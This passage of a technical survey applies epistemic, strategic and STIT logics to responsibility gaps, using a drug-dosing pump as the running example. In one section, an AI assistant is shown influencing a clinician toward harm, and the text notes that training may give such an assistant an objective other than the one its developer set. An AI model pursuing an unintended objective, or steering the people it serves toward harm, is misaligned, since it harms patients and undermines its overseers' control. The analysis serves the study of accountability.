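An encoding can give "Once" the wrong scope, just as it can with "some human". Suppose that a developer understands a controller when she releases it but feels no responsibility for it. A year later a complaint makes her feel responsible, but by then an update has changed the controller in ways she does not understand. Once informed_d and Once aware_d are now both true. But the 2018 text requires her to meet both clauses at the same time, which she never did, so Once (informed_d ∧ aware_d) is false.

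The alternative is a memory flag, met, a proposition that becomes true when Single is true at an open state and stays true from then on. The requirement becomes G (harm → met), which any tool for ordinary temporal logic can handle. In the dosing tree, met is true at lx, ly and the four outcomes that follow them. The flag adds no states there because each state has only one past. If runs with different pasts can reach the same state, the modeller has to split that state into one version with the flag and one without, which at most doubles the number of states. The people in the model must not be able to see the flag, since it could give them information that the real device never shows them.

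Both methods test whether somebody had the required understanding, but an investigator may be unable to establish this afterwards. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore also require a backward link, meaning that the human decisions that led to an outcome must be readily identifiable. They want designers to log all relevant decisions, and argue that without this, outcomes can't be traced back to those decisions even if everyone acted responsibly. A modeller can represent this by adding an investigator, v, who sees only the log. If the log contains the mode and the patient's reaction but not what was on the screen, v cannot distinguish lxB from uxB. At lxB, Once (open ∧ Single) is then true, but K_v Once (open ∧ Single) is false. If the log also records the label, both formulas are true there.

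### "In the position to understand"

K_h covers only part of this phrase, because it leaves out information that the person could get and hasn't.

Suppose the pump has a service page showing its type, which the clinician can open before he picks a mode. Opening it leads from ux to lx and from uy to ly. If he never opens it, Single is false when he picks a mode at ux. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. This suggests that a clinician who could easily have looked was in a position to understand. The following formula expresses this for clause (a):

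able_h = 𝕂_h ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ F (open ∧ informed_h).

The formula able_h means that h knows how to find out the type before the treatment ends. With able_h in place of informed_h, Single is true for all four harmful outcomes if the pump has the service page. Without the page, Single is still true only for the labelled devices.

Without "open" in this formula, the clinician would satisfy it at ux even on a pump with no service page, by learning the type from the outcome. Without 𝕂_h, he would satisfy it even if the page required an access code that nobody had given him, just as the robber counted as able to open the safe. The formula ignores effort, so a thousand-page manual counts as much as a button on the main screen if the model allows him to read it before treatment. A modeller can limit the number of steps, but has to decide what limit is reasonable.

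Clause (b) seems to require actual awareness, although it has the same wording as clause (a). In the weapon example, the programmers fail clause (b) even though somebody could presumably have told them that they were responsible. If the ability to become aware were enough, they would pass, and so would the developer of the pump if a short conversation could change her mind. The ability in clause (a) has to exist when the decision is due, because the commanders fail that clause even though they could perhaps have got more training earlier. Combining able_h with aware_h therefore fits the authors' verdict better than reading both clauses the same way.

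### Pooled knowledge

Another way to relax clause (a) is to let people combine what they know. With distributed knowledge, the condition becomes

**Pooled:** (D_{d,c} type_x ∨ D_{d,c} type_y) ∧ (aware_d ∨ aware_c).

The developer and the clinician have distributed knowledge of the type even without a label, and the clinician knows that he is answerable, so Pooled is true for all four harmful outcomes.

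Pooled is even weaker than Split, which requires some individual to know the type. Suppose the controller is of type x if the training data matches a setting in the pump's software, and of type y otherwise. The developer knows only the training data, and a test engineer knows only the setting. Neither knows the type, so Split is false if nobody else does, but Pooled is true for a group that contains both of them.

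Single can hold even when a team builds the system and no single engineer understands all of the controller, so teamwork is not a good reason to use Pooled instead. If the team members share what they know before the treatment, one of them will know the type, and if that person also accepts being answerable, Single is true without any group operator. Pooled adds the cases in which they never spoke or in which the person who learned the type did not feel answerable, and the tracing condition is supposed to exclude those cases. If the modeller wants to give credit for good communication, it is better to add the meeting or message as an action and test whether somebody satisfies both clauses afterwards.

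### Explainability as a checkable property

The formula able_h tests whether there is a way to look something up. An engineer may instead want to know whether the pump's normal display is enough, on every possible run, for a clinician to work out what he needs. Finkbeiner and Siber's logic can express such requirements. They treat explainability as a property of the whole system that requires an explanation to be available to an agent whenever it is needed, and they leave aside how to present it. The hyperproperties in their title are properties that relate several runs of a system to one another. Knowledge is a hyperproperty because it depends on all the runs that look the same to the agent.

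An explanation in this logic is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. The logic adds an operator for counterfactuals, based on the work of the philosopher David Lewis. The formula φ ◇→ ψ means, roughly, that among the runs where φ is true, ψ is also true in at least one of those most similar to the actual run. The modeller specifies which runs count as similar for each agent.

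Finkbeiner and Siber's example is a company that hires in rounds. In each round, an applicant submits a field (accounting, sales or IT) and a gender, and at the same time a recruiter chooses a preferred combination. The applicant gets an offer if the combinations match. In the explainable version, applicants see the recruiter's preference afterwards, and in the other version they do not. Suppose a woman applies for IT when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. In both versions, she would have got an offer if she had applied for sales. But in the version that hides the preference, she does not know that sales would have got her an offer, because she cannot rule out that the recruiter wanted someone for accounting.

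The requirement that the applicant can always explain a rejection has the form

G (¬offer → K_a (φ₁ ◇→ offer) ∨ K_a (φ₂ ◇→ offer) ∨ …),

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the combinations she could have applied with. Finkbeiner and Siber call it Internal Counterfactual Explainability, because it refers only to the applicant's own attributes. The explainable system satisfies it and the other does not, even though applicants have the same power to get an offer in both.

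For the pump, let modeA and modeB be true at the outcomes that follow each mode. The direct counterpart of the hiring formula is

G (harm → K_c (modeA ◇→ safe) ∨ K_c (modeB ◇→ safe)).

This is true in the dosing model, including at uxB and uyA. After an overdose the clinician can always work out that the other mode would have been safe. That may help the next patient, but it is hindsight again. For the tracing condition, the explanation has to be available while he is still choosing:

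G (choosing → K_c (X modeA ◇→ X safe) ∨ K_c (X modeB ◇→ X safe)),

where "choosing" is true at lx, ly, ux and uy. This formula is false because of ux and uy. It becomes true if every device has a label, or if the type always appears on the main screen. An engineer can therefore use it to compare two displays before anybody has treated a patient with the pump. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can check any formula of their logic on a finite system, but practical tools are still future work. The formula covers only clause (a), so the modeller still has to add aware_c.

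They also define a weaker requirement, under which the applicant need only know that some combination would have got her an offer. As printed, the formula puts the disjunction into the "if" part of the counterfactual: (φ₁ ∨ φ₂ ∨ …) ◇→ offer. Taken literally, this is false after every rejection. The applicant did apply with one of the combinations, so the most similar run is the actual one, which ended without an offer. For the pump, the disjunction can go between the knowledge operator and the counterfactuals instead:

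K_c ((X modeA ◇→ X safe) ∨ (X modeB ◇→ X safe)).

This is true at ux, so it is too weak for clause (a), for the same reason as K_h (type_x ∨ type_y).

Some explanations involve other people's choices. If applicants in the hiring example cannot qualify for accounting, nothing they change about themselves would get them an offer from a recruiter who wants an accountant, so a more general version of the requirement also counts changes to the recruiter's preference. After an overdose at uxB, the clinician might likewise say that the patient would have been safe if the developer had labelled the device. Whether this is true depends on the similarity relation. If it compares the type, the label and the mode, then in the most similar run with a label the clinician still picks mode B and the patient still gets an overdose. If it leaves out the mode, lxA and lxB are equally similar to what happened,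 so it is true that the patient might have been safe but false that the patient would have been. To make the clinician's claim true, the modeller needs an assumption about how the clinician responds to a label.

### Links that run through an AI system

Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, make such an assumption in order to describe how one agent can affect another's choices. Plain stit logic cannot do this in the obvious way, because the following formula is true in every model:

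¬[i] X [j dstit] φ.

No agent can see to it that another agent deliberately sees to something at the next step. No agent can choose between histories that stay together for another step, so if agent i could see to it that agent j deliberately sees to φ, i's choice would guarantee this on every history through the next moment. That would make φ true on all of them, and so inevitable at that moment, but j cannot deliberately see to something inevitable. The result is reasonable, since the clinician could always have picked the other mode. But it means that a developer never strictly makes a clinician, or an AI system with choices of its own, do anything.

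Lorini and Sartor's solution is to mark which of an agent's choices are rational, in the sense that they fit the agent's own preferences. Each agent has at least one such choice at every moment. Let pref_j be true when j's present choice is one of these. They then define influence as

[i infl j] φ = [i] X (pref_j → [j dstit] φ).

In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear lie on a table, and the second person to choose likes apples best and pears least. If the first person eats the apple, the second will eat the banana. She is free to take the pear but prefers the banana, so the first person has influenced her to eat the banana.

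The same operator can describe a chain that includes an AI system. Suppose a hospital adds an AI assistant, a, that can demand a second signature for a mode. The developer sets its objective to saving money, and since mode B uses more of the drug, the assistant demands a signature for mode B. The clinician does not know the controller's type and is short of time, so he prefers mode A. The controller is of type y, and the patient gets an overdose. When the developer sets the objective, this formula is true:

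[d infl a] [a infl c] X harm.

Lorini and Sartor prove that such a chain reduces to a simpler one. In the simpler chain, the developer influences the assistant to create a situation where any choice that fits the clinician's preferences leads to harm.

The chain leads back to the developer, but Single is still false because neither person meets both conditions. The developer knows the type but does not see herself as answerable, while the clinician sees himself as answerable but does not know the type. The assistant links them causally without supplying what either lacks. The influence logic has no knowledge operator, so it cannot express whether the developer foresaw the effect. If a modeller added one, K_d [d infl a] [a infl c] X harm would require her to know how both the assistant and the clinician would respond.

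Influence can help decide who belongs in the chain. An auditor may know the controller's type and accept that he is answerable, yet have no readers for his reports. If the modeller has listed him as part of the chain, he alone makes Single true. Lorini and Sartor also define strong influence, which adds the requirement that the other agent's preferences would not have led to the same result whatever the first agent did. A modeller could count only people who can affect the outcome themselves or strongly influence somebody else in the chain. This would exclude the auditor, but it would go beyond the 2018 definition, which requires only that the person be involved in the system's design or use.

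The modeller needs to choose preferences carefully when the link is a piece of information. In Lorini and Sartor's account, one agent influences another by changing the other's options or what those options are worth to them, as the assistant does by demanding a signature. A label changes neither, since the clinician has the same two modes at lx and ux and wants a safe patient at both. The formula can still describe the label's effect if the modeller marks only mode A as rational at lx and both modes as rational at ux, but this builds the clinician's knowledge into his preferences by hand. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc et al., 2021) presents a logical theory of influence through beliefs, including persuasion and deception.

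For the assistant, a "rational" choice can only mean one that fits the objective it actually pursues. If training has given it a different objective from the one the developer set, marking the choices she expects as rational is a mistake. That mistake could make the formula [d infl a] [a infl c] X harm true in the model but false in the hospital, or the reverse. If the assistant has only one possible response to each setting, it is part of the environment, like the dosing controller, and the formula should connect the developer directly to the clinician.

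## Checking whether some human knowingly could have prevented the harm

The formula Single leaves out the power to prevent harm. A modeller can add it by testing whether somebody knew how to prevent the overdose at some point before it happened.

### Preventing an outcome and bringing it about

The test is based on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for something only if they could have done otherwise. Logicians usually take "could have done otherwise" to mean that the person had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did.

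An agent can see to an outcome without having been able to prevent it, and can fail to prevent an outcome without having seen to it, as two examples in Jiang and Naumov (2025), *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, show. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both the clemency board and the governor support it. If both refuse at the same time, each has seen to it that the prisoner dies, because one refusal is enough. But neither could have prevented the execution, because the other's refusal was enough. Similarly, if two factories stand on a river and the fish die only if both pollute it, then when both do, each could have saved the fish by not polluting, but neither has seen to it that they die.

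The principle is controversial. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated it in 1969 to argue against it, and Fischer and Ravizza's theory, from which the tracing condition comes, does not require alternatives either. Suppose that the clinician wants to harm the patient and picks mode B at lx, unaware that a fault would have caused an overdose in mode A as well. He could not have prevented the overdose, so he is not responsible under the test, though most people would blame him. A modeller who uses the test therefore adds a requirement to the tracing condition that Fischer and Ravizza reject as a general condition of responsibility.

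### Two definitions that include knowledge

Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, define responsibility for groups, with a single person as the smallest case. Given a history that ends in a bad state, a group is responsible if it meets two conditions:

1. At some earlier state on the history, the group had a uniform strategy that avoids all bad states on every path that can follow.
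2. No smaller group inside it had such a strategy.

In one example, four visitors tamper with a king's wine. North has 1 gram of poison and East has 3, while West has 3 grams of antidote and South has 5. One gram of either substance neutralises one gram of the other, but 4 leftover grams of either are lethal. North and East go first, then West and South, and nobody sees what the others do. All four add everything they have to the cup, which leaves 4 grams of antidote, and the king dies.

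No visitor alone could have guaranteed his survival. North and South could have done so together by keeping their pills, because the other two hold only 3 grams each. East and South could have done the same, and so could West and South, if West had used his pill and South had not. The fourth responsible group is North, East and West. Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide responsibility among individuals using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each person adds to the groups they might join. South gets one half, and the others get one sixth each.

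The first condition has a flaw when applied to the pump. As printed, it uses the objective reading of strategies, so the clinician counts as responsible for the overdose at uxB even though he could not have known which mode to pick. The informal definition requires that the group could have avoided the outcome "given their knowledge", which fits the subjective reading better.

On the subjective reading, neither person alone is responsible at uxB, but the two together are, because of the joint plan they had at sx. The Shapley value then gives each of them one half. This helps describe what went wrong between them, but the tracing condition requires one human, so two half shares do not satisfy it.

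*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) defines blame for games in which everyone acts once, at the same time. A group C is blamable for φ, written B_C φ, if φ is true and the group had a combination of actions that, whatever the others did, would have made φ false in every starting situation the group could not distinguish from the actual one.

They illustrate it with a truck with failed brakes and a car approaching the same crossing. The car must speed up to avoid a slow truck and slow down to avoid a fast one. A human driver who cannot tell the truck's speed is not blamable for the collision, but a self-driving car that has received the exact speed by radio is. The human driver and the self-driving car differ in the same way as the clinician at ux and the clinician at lx.

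In this logic, a group pools its members' knowledge. If we treat the pump's last step as a game with two starting situations, ux and uy, the clinician alone is not blamable at uxB, but the clinician and the developer together are, because their pooled knowledge identifies mode A as safe. Unlike under the 2019 definition, this result does not depend on whether the developer had a chance to label the device or any other way to tell the clinician anything.

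One of the logic's axioms looks like clause (b) of the tracing condition:

B_C φ → K_C (φ → B_C φ).

It means that whoever is blamable for an outcome knew beforehand that they would be blamable if it happened. Clause (b) does not follow from this, because K_C covers everything implied by what the group can observe, even if no one has worked it out. The model therefore still needs the separate proposition aware_d.

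### Computing who could have prevented an outcome

For processes with several steps, Naumov and Tao extend the backward method they apply to the missile procedure. The extended method works on any decision tree that ends in one of two outcomes, here "safe" and "harm". For a person a and an outcome o, win_a(o) is the set of states the method collects starting from the endings with outcome o.

A person is responsible at an ending if the path to it passes through a state where they could have guaranteed the opposite outcome.

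This ignores knowledge. The epistemic version, ewin_a(o), starts from the same endings but adds states under different rules:

- A state v is in the set if a has one action that leads only to states in the set, both from v and from every state that a cannot distinguish from v.
- A state v is also in the set if every action that a has at v leads only to states in the set.

The ordinary backward method can combine mode A at ux with mode B at uy, and the first rule prevents this. The second rule covers people who temporarily forget something they knew. Suppose the clinician reads the label on his pump and then, at a change of shift, forgets which of two pumps he has. Pressing any button on his pump brings the label back, but pressing any button on the other starts a treatment. While he is confused, he does not know that pressing a button is harmless. But before the change of shift he knew that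 he would see the label again whatever he pressed, so Naumov and Tao count him as having known how to keep the patient safe. Their own examples of deliberate forgetting include a judge telling a jury to ignore certain evidence. Nobody forgets anything in the dosing tree, so the second rule adds no states there.

A person is epistemically responsible at an ending if the path to it passes through a state in their ewin set for the opposite outcome. The endings where nobody is epistemically responsible form the epistemic gap.

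The table gives the sets for the pump, leaving out the endings themselves.

| Set | States before the end of treatment |
|---|---|
| win_c(safe) | r, sx, sy, lx, ly, ux, uy |
| win_c(harm) | r, sx, sy, lx, ly, ux, uy |
| ewin_c(safe) | lx, ly |
| ewin_c(harm) | lx, ly |
| all four sets for the developer | none |

If responsibility does not require knowledge, the clinician is responsible at all eight endings, because he can guarantee either outcome from every state. If it does, ux and uy drop out of his sets because no mode has the same result at both, and sx, sy and r drop out because the developer may stay silent. He remains responsible at the four endings with a label. The other four, uxA, uxB, uyA and uyB, form the epistemic gap. Two of them are harmful, so half of the harmful outcomes cannot be traced to anyone who knew how to prevent them.

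The gap also contains two safe endings. At uxA the clinician happened to pick the right mode, and nobody is responsible for the patient's safety because nobody knew how to bring about an overdose. This makes sense if the question is who deserves credit, but only the harmful endings matter for the tracing condition. Jiang and Naumov likewise count a gap only where the outcome violates some requirement.

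In the notation of alternating-time logic, with constructive knowledge and the past operator Once, the requirement for the pump is

G (harm → Once (𝕂_d ⟨⟨d⟩⟩ G safe ∨ 𝕂_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ G safe)).

This formula is a new combination of published operators. It is false on the runs to uxB and uyA and true on the others. Unlike the formula for Single, it does not need the proposition "open" to exclude hindsight, because after an overdose nobody has a strategy that keeps the patient safe at every step from then on.

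### Why gap-free processes need dictators

For processes with two possible outcomes, Naumov and Tao call a person a dictator at a state if that person can guarantee either outcome from there. A process is an elected dictatorship if every path from start to finish passes through a state with a dictator, who may be a different person on each path. They prove that when everyone has perfect information, such a process has no gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

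If every path has a dictator, the process has no gap, because the dictator could have guaranteed the opposite of whatever happened. For the converse, suppose that a process has no gap but one of its paths has no dictator. Somebody is responsible at the end of that path, so at some point on it somebody could guarantee an outcome. Take the first such state, and say Ann can guarantee safety there. She is not a dictator, so she cannot guarantee harm. Events can then continue to a safe ending without her ever becoming able to guarantee harm. Nobody else can guarantee harm on this stretch either, because Ann can still guarantee safety. Before this stretch, nobody could guarantee either outcome. So nobody could ever have prevented this safe ending, which means the process has a gap and contradicts the assumption.

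A dictator does not have to make the decision. In one of their examples, a dean can approve a proposal, reject it, or pass it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee a result, so none is ever responsible. The dean is responsible even for what the committee decides, because she could have decided the other way herself. Similarly, a company's process could be free of responsibility gaps if a director delegates every decision but could have made each one herself.

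With imperfect information, the result involves two kinds of dictator. An epistemic dictator knows how to guarantee each of the two outcomes. A semi-epistemic dictator knows how to guarantee one and is able to guarantee the other, but may not know how. Having an epistemic dictator on every path is sufficient but not necessary to rule out an epistemic gap, while having at least a semi-epistemic dictator on every path is necessary but not sufficient.

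Having a semi-epistemic dictator on every path does not guarantee that someone is epistemically responsible for the outcome. In 2017, for example, candidates drew straws for a tied seat on Northumberland County Council in England. Suppose Alice holds the straws, and Bob can either concede or draw a straw, winning the seat if he draws the right one. Bob knows how to lose and is able to win, but does not know which straw wins, so he is a semi-epistemic dictator on every path. If he draws the wrong straw, however, nobody is epistemically responsible for his defeat, because nobody knew how to make him win.

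A process can have someone responsible on every path without having an epistemic dictator on every path. One person may know only how to bring about "no" and so be responsible on a path that ends in "yes", while other people who knew how to bring about "yes" are responsible on the paths that end in "no".

The theorems also require exactly two outcomes, because only then does preventing one outcome amount to guaranteeing the other. Suppose that a dose can be too high, correct or too low. A clinician picks one of three programs, each of which rules out a different one of these results, and a nurse then decides between the remaining two by adjusting the dose. Whatever happens, the clinician could have picked the program that rules it out, so there is no gap. Neither person is a dictator, because the clinician can't guarantee any single result and the nurse can choose between only two of the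 three. If the modeller merges "correct" and "too low" into "no overdose", there are only two outcomes and the theorems apply.

### Whether a veto is enough

Suppose the developer can also withhold the device after training, so that sx and sy each have a third successor where the patient gets no dose from this pump. If those endings count as safe, sx and sy belong to ewin_d(safe). All four harmful outcomes then trace to her, because she knew how to prevent each of them. The table compares this with a variant in which the clinician can instead refuse to use an unlabelled pump.

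| Who is responsible for the overdose | lxB | lyA | uxB | uyA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ignoring knowledge | clinician | clinician | clinician | clinician |
| Original model, with knowledge | clinician | clinician | nobody | nobody |
| Developer may withhold the device | both | both | developer | developer |
| Clinician may refuse an unlabelled pump | clinician | clinician | clinician | clinician |

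A veto closes a gap easily, perhaps too easily, because it requires no understanding of the device. If the developer could not tell the two types apart, she could still prevent an overdose from either by withholding the device, so she would still count as knowing how to prevent it. So would a manager who knows nothing about pumps but can cancel any product. What else the person did doesn't matter either. At lxB, the developer has labelled the device correctly and the clinician has ignored the label, but both are responsible. Whether the developer took an unreasonable risk by releasing the device is a separate question.

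The model also counts a veto that nobody would use the same as any other available action. Bills in England have long needed the monarch's assent, but *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) reports that the last monarch to withhold it from the English Parliament was Queen Anne, in 1707. If a company would dismiss any developer who held back a finished pump, the modeller should consider whether to include withholding as an option.

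A veto also makes its holder responsible only for an action, not for its absence. Each missile officer can prevent a launch and is therefore responsible if one happens. But if the President refuses to answer a nuclear attack, nobody is responsible for the lack of a response, since nobody could have guaranteed one. The pump has the same problem if going without treatment also harms the patient. The developer then cannot guarantee safety, so none of the four overdoses can be traced to her any longer. If she withholds the device, nobody is responsible for the harm that follows.

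Even where the veto works, clause (b) can fail. To require power and awareness of the same person at the same time, the modeller can use

G (harm → ∃h Once (aware_h ∧ 𝕂_h ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ G safe)).

If the developer may withhold the device, the condition is still false on the runs to uxB and uyA, because she does not see herself as answerable. If the clinician may refuse an unlabelled pump, the condition is true on every run. Letting the clinician, who already accepts responsibility, block the pump's use is therefore more effective here than letting the developer, who knows the type, do so.

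The clinician at ux still does not know the type, so he fails clause (a) as Single states it. Adding informed_h to the formula would bring back the failures at uxB and uyA. There is a case for holding him responsible for acting without understanding because, like the driver who chose to drink, he made an earlier choice, to use a pump whose type he knew he did not know. But that would not satisfy the tracing condition, which requires somebody who understands.

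### Whether the silent developer is to blame

In the original model, the developer has no veto and cannot guarantee the patient's safety, so she is not responsible for the overdose at uxB. But she did know what the clinician should have done. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) provides a logic for such cases, in which the formula B_C^D φ means that φ is true and that C knew how D could have prevented it.

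The idea comes from an American court case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff. He had told a psychiatrist at the university's clinic that he meant to do so. Her parents could have taken her away for a while, but they did not know when she would be in danger. The university could estimate when, so it knew how the parents could have prevented her death. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in this position must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may include a warning.

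The logic covers only games in which everybody acts once, so in the pump example it applies to the last step, with ux and uy as the starting situations. After an overdose at uxB, B_d^c harm is true because the developer knew the type was x, and mode A would have kept the patient safe. The formula refers to what she knew before the clinician acted, since Naumov and Tao hold that nobody should be blamed for something they only learned how to prevent afterwards.

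By itself, this formula does not show that she failed to warn him. It is also true at lxB, where she labelled the device and he picked the wrong mode anyway. To exclude that case, the modeller can add that the clinician did not know how to prevent the harm:

B_d^c harm ∧ ¬B_c harm.

Among the harmful outcomes, this is true only at uxB and uyA. It still does not express that she could have warned him. In the published model of the Tarasoff case, only Poddar and the parents have actions, so the university has no action that would count as a warning. For the pump, the missing condition is 𝕂_d ⟨⟨d⟩⟩ X 𝕂_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe, which is true at sx, so she knew how to give him that know-how. With this condition added, it is reasonable to call the silent developer blamable for not warning him, although a warning would not have guaranteed the patient's safety.

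We can also hold her responsible by treating the responsibility gap as an outcome in its own right. If she labels the device, the clinician is epistemically responsible at every ending that can follow. She therefore knew how to prevent a gap, and if she stays silent, she is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the overdose. This one extra level of responsibility is enough to close the gap for the pump. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) considers how to decide whether a given number of levels is enough to close the gap in a group decision.

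### When more than one person is responsible

Closing a gap can produce the opposite problem, which researchers call diffusion of responsibility, where two or more people are responsible for the same outcome. Each may then leave the matter to the others or blame them afterwards. For example, if the US President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

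Naumov and Tao study diffusion in processes where people take turns and see all earlier moves. They prove that a process with two people avoids diffusion only if one of them is a dictator from the start, and that a process with more people avoids it only if it is an elected dictatorship. The pump fits this pattern if the model ignores the clinician's ignorance. In the original model, the clinician is a dictator throughout and there is no diffusion. Once the developer may withhold the device, the clinician can no longer guarantee every outcome, and both are responsible for every overdose. When the model includes the clinician's ignorance, the developer is responsible whether or not she labels the device, and the clinician is responsible only if she does.

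The order in which people act can affect who is responsible. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. Each picks a red, white or blue costume, and the judges disqualify the team unless Ann's costume matches that of at least one of the men. If they all choose without seeing the others' choices, nobody can guarantee a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first, each man can match her, so both are responsible for a disqualification. If the men choose first, only Ann is responsible, because she can always match one of them. Changing the order does not help in the clemency case, however. If whoever decides first refuses, the prisoner dies and nobody is responsible, since neither party could have saved him.

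In their model, n agents act once each in a fixed order and know all earlier actions. A formula γ describes the acceptable combinations of actions. Agent i is responsible for a violation of γ if, given the earlier actions, there was an action for i that would have satisfied γ whatever the later agents did. With v_i for the variables that agent i sets, this condition is

∃v_i ∀v_{i+1} … ∀v_n γ.

A process is gap-free if every violation has at least one responsible agent, and diffusion-free if no violation has more than one. Jiang and Naumov ask how hard it is to check these properties when the input is the formula γ, which can be far shorter than a table of all combinations. Checking whether a process is diffusion-free is Π₂-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that asks whether, for every setting of some variables, there is a setting of others that makes a formula true. Checking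 whether it is gap-free is Π₃-complete, which adds another "for every", because every violation needs an agent with an action that works for every combination of later actions.

Surprisingly, checking for both at once is only Π₂-complete, a lower class than checking for gaps alone. The proof depends on the first agent who can guarantee an acceptable result. That agent is responsible for any violation that follows, so if no one else is to be responsible, the later agents' choices must not affect the result.

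If the developer can withhold the pump, she is the first agent who can guarantee that no overdose happens. Exactly one person would therefore be responsible for every overdose only if the clinician's choice of mode made no difference once the developer had released the pump. The alternative is to remove the developer's power to withhold the pump and ensure that every pump has a label, so that only the clinician is responsible.

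## Choosing what to model-check and what it costs

The last three sections gave several formulas for almost the same requirement on the dosing controller. A program can check some of them quickly even on large models, but no general algorithm exists for others. The difference depends mainly on what the program has to search for. It can find out what the clinician knows by comparing a few states, but it may have to try whole strategies to find out what he could knowingly have ensured.

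### What each kind of formula costs

Complexity theory groups problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input:

- **P**: the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.
- **NP**: a program can verify a proposed solution that quickly, but may have to try a huge number of candidates to find one.
- **Δ₂P**: the problem would be in P if the program got free answers to NP questions along the way.
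- **PSPACE**: the memory grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, though the time may grow much faster.
- **EXPTIME**: the time may grow exponentially.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. No algorithm solves an undecidable problem for every input.

| Kind of formula | Example for the pump | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and branching time | K_c type_x, EF harm | in P |
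| Strategies with perfect information | ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ G safe, ignoring what the clinician can't see | P-complete |
| Uniform strategies without memory | ⟨⟨c⟩⟩_ir G safe | Δ₂P-complete |
| Uniform strategies with perfect recall | ⟨⟨d,c⟩⟩ G safe, if both remember everything | EXPTIME-complete for one person, undecidable for groups |
| Seeing to it that | [c dstit] X harm | PSPACE-complete |

The results for knowledge, time and strategies come from Jamroga's survey, except for the undecidability proof, which comes from Dima and Ţiplea (2011), *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. Herzig and colleagues proved the PSPACE result for seeing-to-it-that logic. Their input is a list of facts about who controls and attempts what, which can be far shorter than a list of states, so this result is not directly comparable with the others.

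Jamroga's figures are based on the number of transitions in a model, which can be very large. The pump model has only 22, including the loops at the outcomes, but if ten people act at once with four options each, a single state has more than a million combinations of actions. When Jamroga instead measures a model by its states, agents and a compact set of rules for the transitions, checking for strategies with perfect information is no longer in an easier class than checking for uniform strategies without memory. Both are then in the class one level above Δ₂P.

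The number of states grows in a similar way. A device with 30 independent on-off settings has about a billion states, although its description fits on a page. When the input is a compact description like this, model checking is PSPACE-complete even for plain branching-time formulas, and EXPTIME-complete for formulas about strategies with perfect information.

### The labelling algorithm on the pump

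The standard algorithm works through a formula from its smallest parts to the whole, marking the states where each part is true. For ¬φ it marks the states it did not mark for φ, and for φ ∧ ψ the states it marked for both. For K_i φ it marks a state s only if it has marked φ at every state that i cannot distinguish from s. The running time is proportional to the size of the model times the number of parts in the formula.

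The tracing requirement G (harm → Once (open ∧ Single)) looks back in time, which the basic algorithm does not handle. But a check that begins at the root r can use future operators only. Let "traced" be short for open ∧ Single, so that it is true where somebody meets both clauses before the treatment ends. The requirement then becomes

¬E (¬traced U harm),

where E means "on at least one path". In words, no path leads to harm without first passing through a traced state. This version needs neither a past operator nor a memory flag.

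| Part of the formula | Marked states |
|---|---|
| type_x | sx, lx, ux, lxA, lxB, uxA, uxB |
| K_c type_x | lx, lxA, lxB, uxA, uxB |
| K_c type_y | ly, lyA, lyB, uyA, uyB |
| informed_c ∧ aware_c | the ten states where the clinician knows the type |
| informed_d ∧ aware_d | none |
| traced | lx, ly |
| E (¬traced U harm) | lxB, lyA, uxB, uyA, ux, uy, sx, sy, r |

For the last row, the algorithm starts with the four harmful outcomes and repeatedly adds any untraced state that has a transition into the set. It adds ux and uy, then sx and sy, and finally r. It never adds lx or ly, because they are traced. Since r is in the set, the requirement is false at r. The order in which the algorithm added the states also gives a counterexample, in which training produces type x, the developer stays silent, and the clinician picks mode B.

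For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ X φ, the algorithm marks each state where A has a joint action that makes φ true in the next state, whatever the other agents do. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G φ, it starts with all the states where φ is true and repeatedly removes those from which A cannot keep the next state inside the set.

For ⟨⟨d⟩⟩ G safe, the algorithm starts with the pump's eleven safe states. In the first round it removes lx, ly, ux and uy, because the clinician may pick the wrong mode there. It removes sx and sy in the second round and r in the third, leaving only the four safe outcomes. For ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ G safe, it removes nothing, because the clinician has a safe mode at both ux and uy. The algorithm doesn't use the clinician's indistinguishability links, so the formula comes out true at r even though he can't carry out the strategy.

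### Why uniform strategies cost more

With perfect information, the algorithm can choose the best action at each state separately, but a uniform strategy must use the same action at all states that look the same, such as ux and uy. In a larger model, one choice may apply at dozens of states, and whether it is good may depend on all the other choices. With twenty groups of look-alike states and two actions in each, there are about a million uniform strategies.

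Schobbens proved this difficulty is real by turning a logical puzzle into a game for one player. The puzzle is to choose truth values for the variables in a list of clauses, such as "p or q" and "not p or q", so that every clause is true. The player goes through the clauses and declares a value for each variable she meets. If the value makes the clause true, she moves on to the next clause. Otherwise she tries the next variable in the same clause, and she loses if there are none left. All the states where she declares a value for p look alike to her, so she must give p the same value every time.

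She has a uniform winning strategy exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast general method for finding uniform strategies would therefore solve these puzzles quickly, and deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. The pump's unlabelled states correspond to the puzzle with clauses "p" and "not p", where the value that satisfies one clause makes the other false.

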